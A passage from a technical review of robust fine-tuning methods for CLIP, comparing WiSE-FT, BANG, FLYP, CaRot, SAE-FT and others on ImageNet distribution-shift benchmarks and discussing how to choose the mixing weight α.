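At p = 0.9, accuracy rises from 86.5% to 97.3%. (The paper's main text gives the single-model accuracy as 1 − p³/9, but its proof and simulation agree with the formula above.)

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added to each image. In training, the colour of every patch predicted the digit. At p = 0.8, two networks trained from different starting points scored 48.6% and 49.3%, while averaging their outputs gave 55.3%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks gave 64.9%. In a control, all 32 patches in an image had the same colour, so every network learned the same shortcut. Single networks and averages of 2 or 16 networks all scored about 28%. Combining models with different shortcuts can therefore improve robustness, at least when researchers build the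 shortcuts into the data.

#### Evidence from CLIP

For CLIP, Lin and colleagues counted the images that WiSE-FT got right but the zero-shot and fine-tuned models both got wrong. These outnumbered the images that only WiSE-FT got wrong, especially on the shifted datasets. The images that only WiSE-FT got wrong made up about 0.5% of each dataset.

But ordinary ensembling can produce the same pattern. Averaging classifiers usually helps when they make different errors, whatever causes them. The brown dog's scores would average to the same correct answer if the 0.6s came from random errors rather than from grass and fur.

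One way to compare the two accounts is to check whether averaging helps more under shift than on ImageNet. If we chose between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models by tossing a coin for each image, the expected accuracy would be the midpoint of their two accuracies. This is how far WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 exceeds that midpoint, calculated from Wortsman and colleagues' results:

| Encoder and fine-tuning | Gain on ImageNet | Gain on the five shifted sets |
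|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px, linear probe | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end-to-end | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16, linear probe | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The gains are about the same size on ImageNet, where any shortcuts learned from ImageNet still work. Lin and colleagues' theory makes no prediction about this, because it assumes that every model is almost perfect on the training distribution. We would expect similar gains from ordinary ensembling, but they don't rule out a role for shortcuts, since zero-shot CLIP may have some that fail on ImageNet.

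Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the scores of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6 trained separately with the Noisy Student method. The EfficientNet averaged only 62.3% on the shifted sets, but the combination reached 75.9%, the same as combining zero-shot CLIP with its own probe. So the second classifier doesn't have to share CLIP's features or come from fine-tuning CLIP. This fits both accounts too, because the EfficientNet may have different shortcuts, different useful knowledge, or both.

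One of Lin and colleagues' predictions is more specific to their theory. Compared with averaging scores, averaging weights puts more emphasis on features that both models use, so it should work better when those features are mostly reliable. As predicted, averaging weights was better on the shifted ImageNet sets but not on four datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which ImageNet training teaches fewer relevant features. However, they call their assumption about which features the models share a conjecture. The prediction also doesn't apply to linear probes, for which the two kinds of averaging are identical.

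#### Overconfident fine-tuned models

Lin and colleagues also found that end-to-end fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident under shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was 37% accurate but gave its chosen class an average probability above 70%. When the zero-shot model was right and the fine-tuned model was wrong, the fine-tuned model had the larger margin on average. The favourable pattern of margins in linear probes therefore doesn't fully carry over to end-to-end fine-tuning.

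BANG makes the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging. It uses label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Using both raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from WiSE-FT's 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (81.7% to 81.6%).

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from lower confidence, because Mixup also made the fine-tuned model itself 3 points more accurate under shift. To isolate the effect of confidence, Lin and colleagues reduced the ordinary fine-tuned model's share of the average, which raised shifted accuracy to 64.1%. But this is just WiSE-FT with a different α, which they chose separately for each shifted set using its test labels. Choosing from the same four values of α in Wortsman and colleagues' results gives 63.9%.

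### Fine-tuning while staying close to the original model

Other methods change the training itself. FLYP, short for "fine-tune like you pretrain", keeps CLIP's original image-text loss. It turns each ImageNet label into a caption and trains both encoders to match images with captions. For a batch of N images with vectors xᵢ and caption vectors sᵢ, it minimises

−(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(xᵢ·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·sⱼ/τ)) + log(exp(xᵢ·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·sᵢ/τ))]

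where τ is the temperature. The first term picks out the right caption for each image and the second picks out the right image for each caption. The text encoder still supplies the head, so the class boundaries depend on captions throughout training.

*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (CAR-FT) adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss, meant to preserve CLIP's ability to recognise context, such as whether an image is a photograph or a sketch. The model compares each image with captions that describe different contexts, which gives a probability for each context. The penalty grows as these probabilities move away from the original model's, and it is applied to the image encoder.

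CaRot, short for calibrated robust fine-tuning, adds self-distillation to FLYP. The model learns to match the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's own:

μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

Wortsman and colleagues show that an exponential moving average of the weights, with decay β, is a form of WiSE-FT if it starts from the pretrained weights θ₀. After T steps it equals β^T · θ₀ plus (1 − β^T) times an average of the weights during training, which is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T applied to the averaged training weights. A teacher that starts from θ₀ therefore pulls the model back towards its original predictions.

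The strongest recent methods include StarFT from 2025, whose penalty involves descriptions of backgrounds, and SAE-FT from 2026. In SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features, so that each image activates a small number of interpretable directions. They then fine-tune the image encoder with the loss

L = L_CE + λ₁‖Δr − DΔs‖² + (λ₂/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|

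Here L_CE is the classification loss, Δr is the change in the image's feature vector, Δs is the change in its activations s, and D turns activations back into features. The second term penalises feature changes that the autoencoder's directions can't represent. In the third term, p is the number of directions, and mₖ is 1 if the image activated direction k in the zero-shot model and 0 otherwise. This term therefore penalises activating new directions but not changing the strength of those already active.

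The table compares the methods on ViT-B/16. The L2 row shows a simpler method that Morelli and colleagues tested, which penalises only ‖Δr‖², the squared change in the features.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
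| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 64.4 |
| L2 penalty on features | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 66.5 |

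Newer methods have made little progress on shifted accuracy in this comparison. SAE-FT averages only 0.2 points above WiSE-FT on the shifted sets, though it is 1.2 points more accurate on ImageNet. BANG, from 2023, still has the highest shifted average. The scores come from several research groups, so small differences mean little. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model averaged 54.9% on these four sets, 4.2 points below the standard fine-tuning in the table, so WiSE-FT had more shifted accuracy to recover.

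The L2 row is the most informative about the cause, because the L2 penalty does almost as well as SAE-FT without referring to backgrounds, contexts or any other possible shortcut. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT is only marginally better than such simple penalties, and they present better control and interpretability as its main advantages.

But keeping the features close to the originals can't be the whole explanation. A linear probe doesn't change them at all, yet Wortsman and colleagues' probe on the same encoder averaged only 58.5% on these four sets, six points below the L2 method. The head may account for much of the difference. End-to-end fine-tuning usually starts from the zero-shot head and may keep much of it, while a fully trained probe replaces it. Consistent with this, Wortsman and colleagues also got good compromises between ImageNet and shifted accuracy by penalising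 a linear head for moving away from the zero-shot head, or by training it to match the zero-shot head's outputs. WiSE-FT matched or beat these methods.

Staying close to the original model helps only if that model is good at the task. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 does very badly on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Its macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight, is 11.0 on images from new locations. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, standard fine-tuning raised this to 35.6, while WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 reached 30.8 and the L2 penalty 34.7. SAE-FT reached 38.1, but its results varied by 1.6 points between runs. Wortsman and colleagues found that WiSE-FT improved on standard fine-tuning on iWildCam with a larger CLIP model, so how close to stay to the original model depends on the encoder as well as the task.

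Changing fewer weights may also be enough. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, when updating only one layer of CLIP, is competitive on ImageNet with full fine-tuning, LP-FT and WiSE-FT.

### Choosing α without shifted test labels

Many of the best published results depend on settings that researchers chose using accuracy on the shifted datasets. A practitioner may not have labelled images from the conditions where the model will run, or even know what those conditions will be.

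ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing α, just as it is for choosing the learning rate. For the linear probe on ViT-L/14@336px, raising α from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves ImageNet accuracy at 85.3% but lowers average shifted accuracy from 74.8% to 73.3%. For end-to-end fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy is highest when α is between 0.65 and 0.75, while shifted accuracy is highest at 0.4. The best α also differs between shifted datasets, from about 0.25 for ImageNet-R to 0.7 for ImageNetV2.

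The choice of α can also distort comparisons between methods. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports that WiSE-FT on ViT-B/16 reaches 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and averages 61.9% on the four shifted sets in the table above. That average is 2.5 points lower than the one in the table. Both accuracies are very close to Wortsman and colleagues' results at α = 0.7, so the lower average is probably due to a different α rather than a failure to reproduce the method.

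Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the two CLIP models, this value gives an average shifted accuracy within 0.5 points of the best α. It works less well for BASIC-L, the most accurate zero-shot model they tested, which averages 83.4% on the shifted sets at α = 0.5 but 84.1% zero-shot. At α = 0.1, BASIC-L averages 85.0%, and its ImageNet accuracy is still 1.3 points above the zero-shot level. But its ImageNet accuracy is higher at α = 0.5, so someone with only ImageNet labels would have no reason to choose 0.1.
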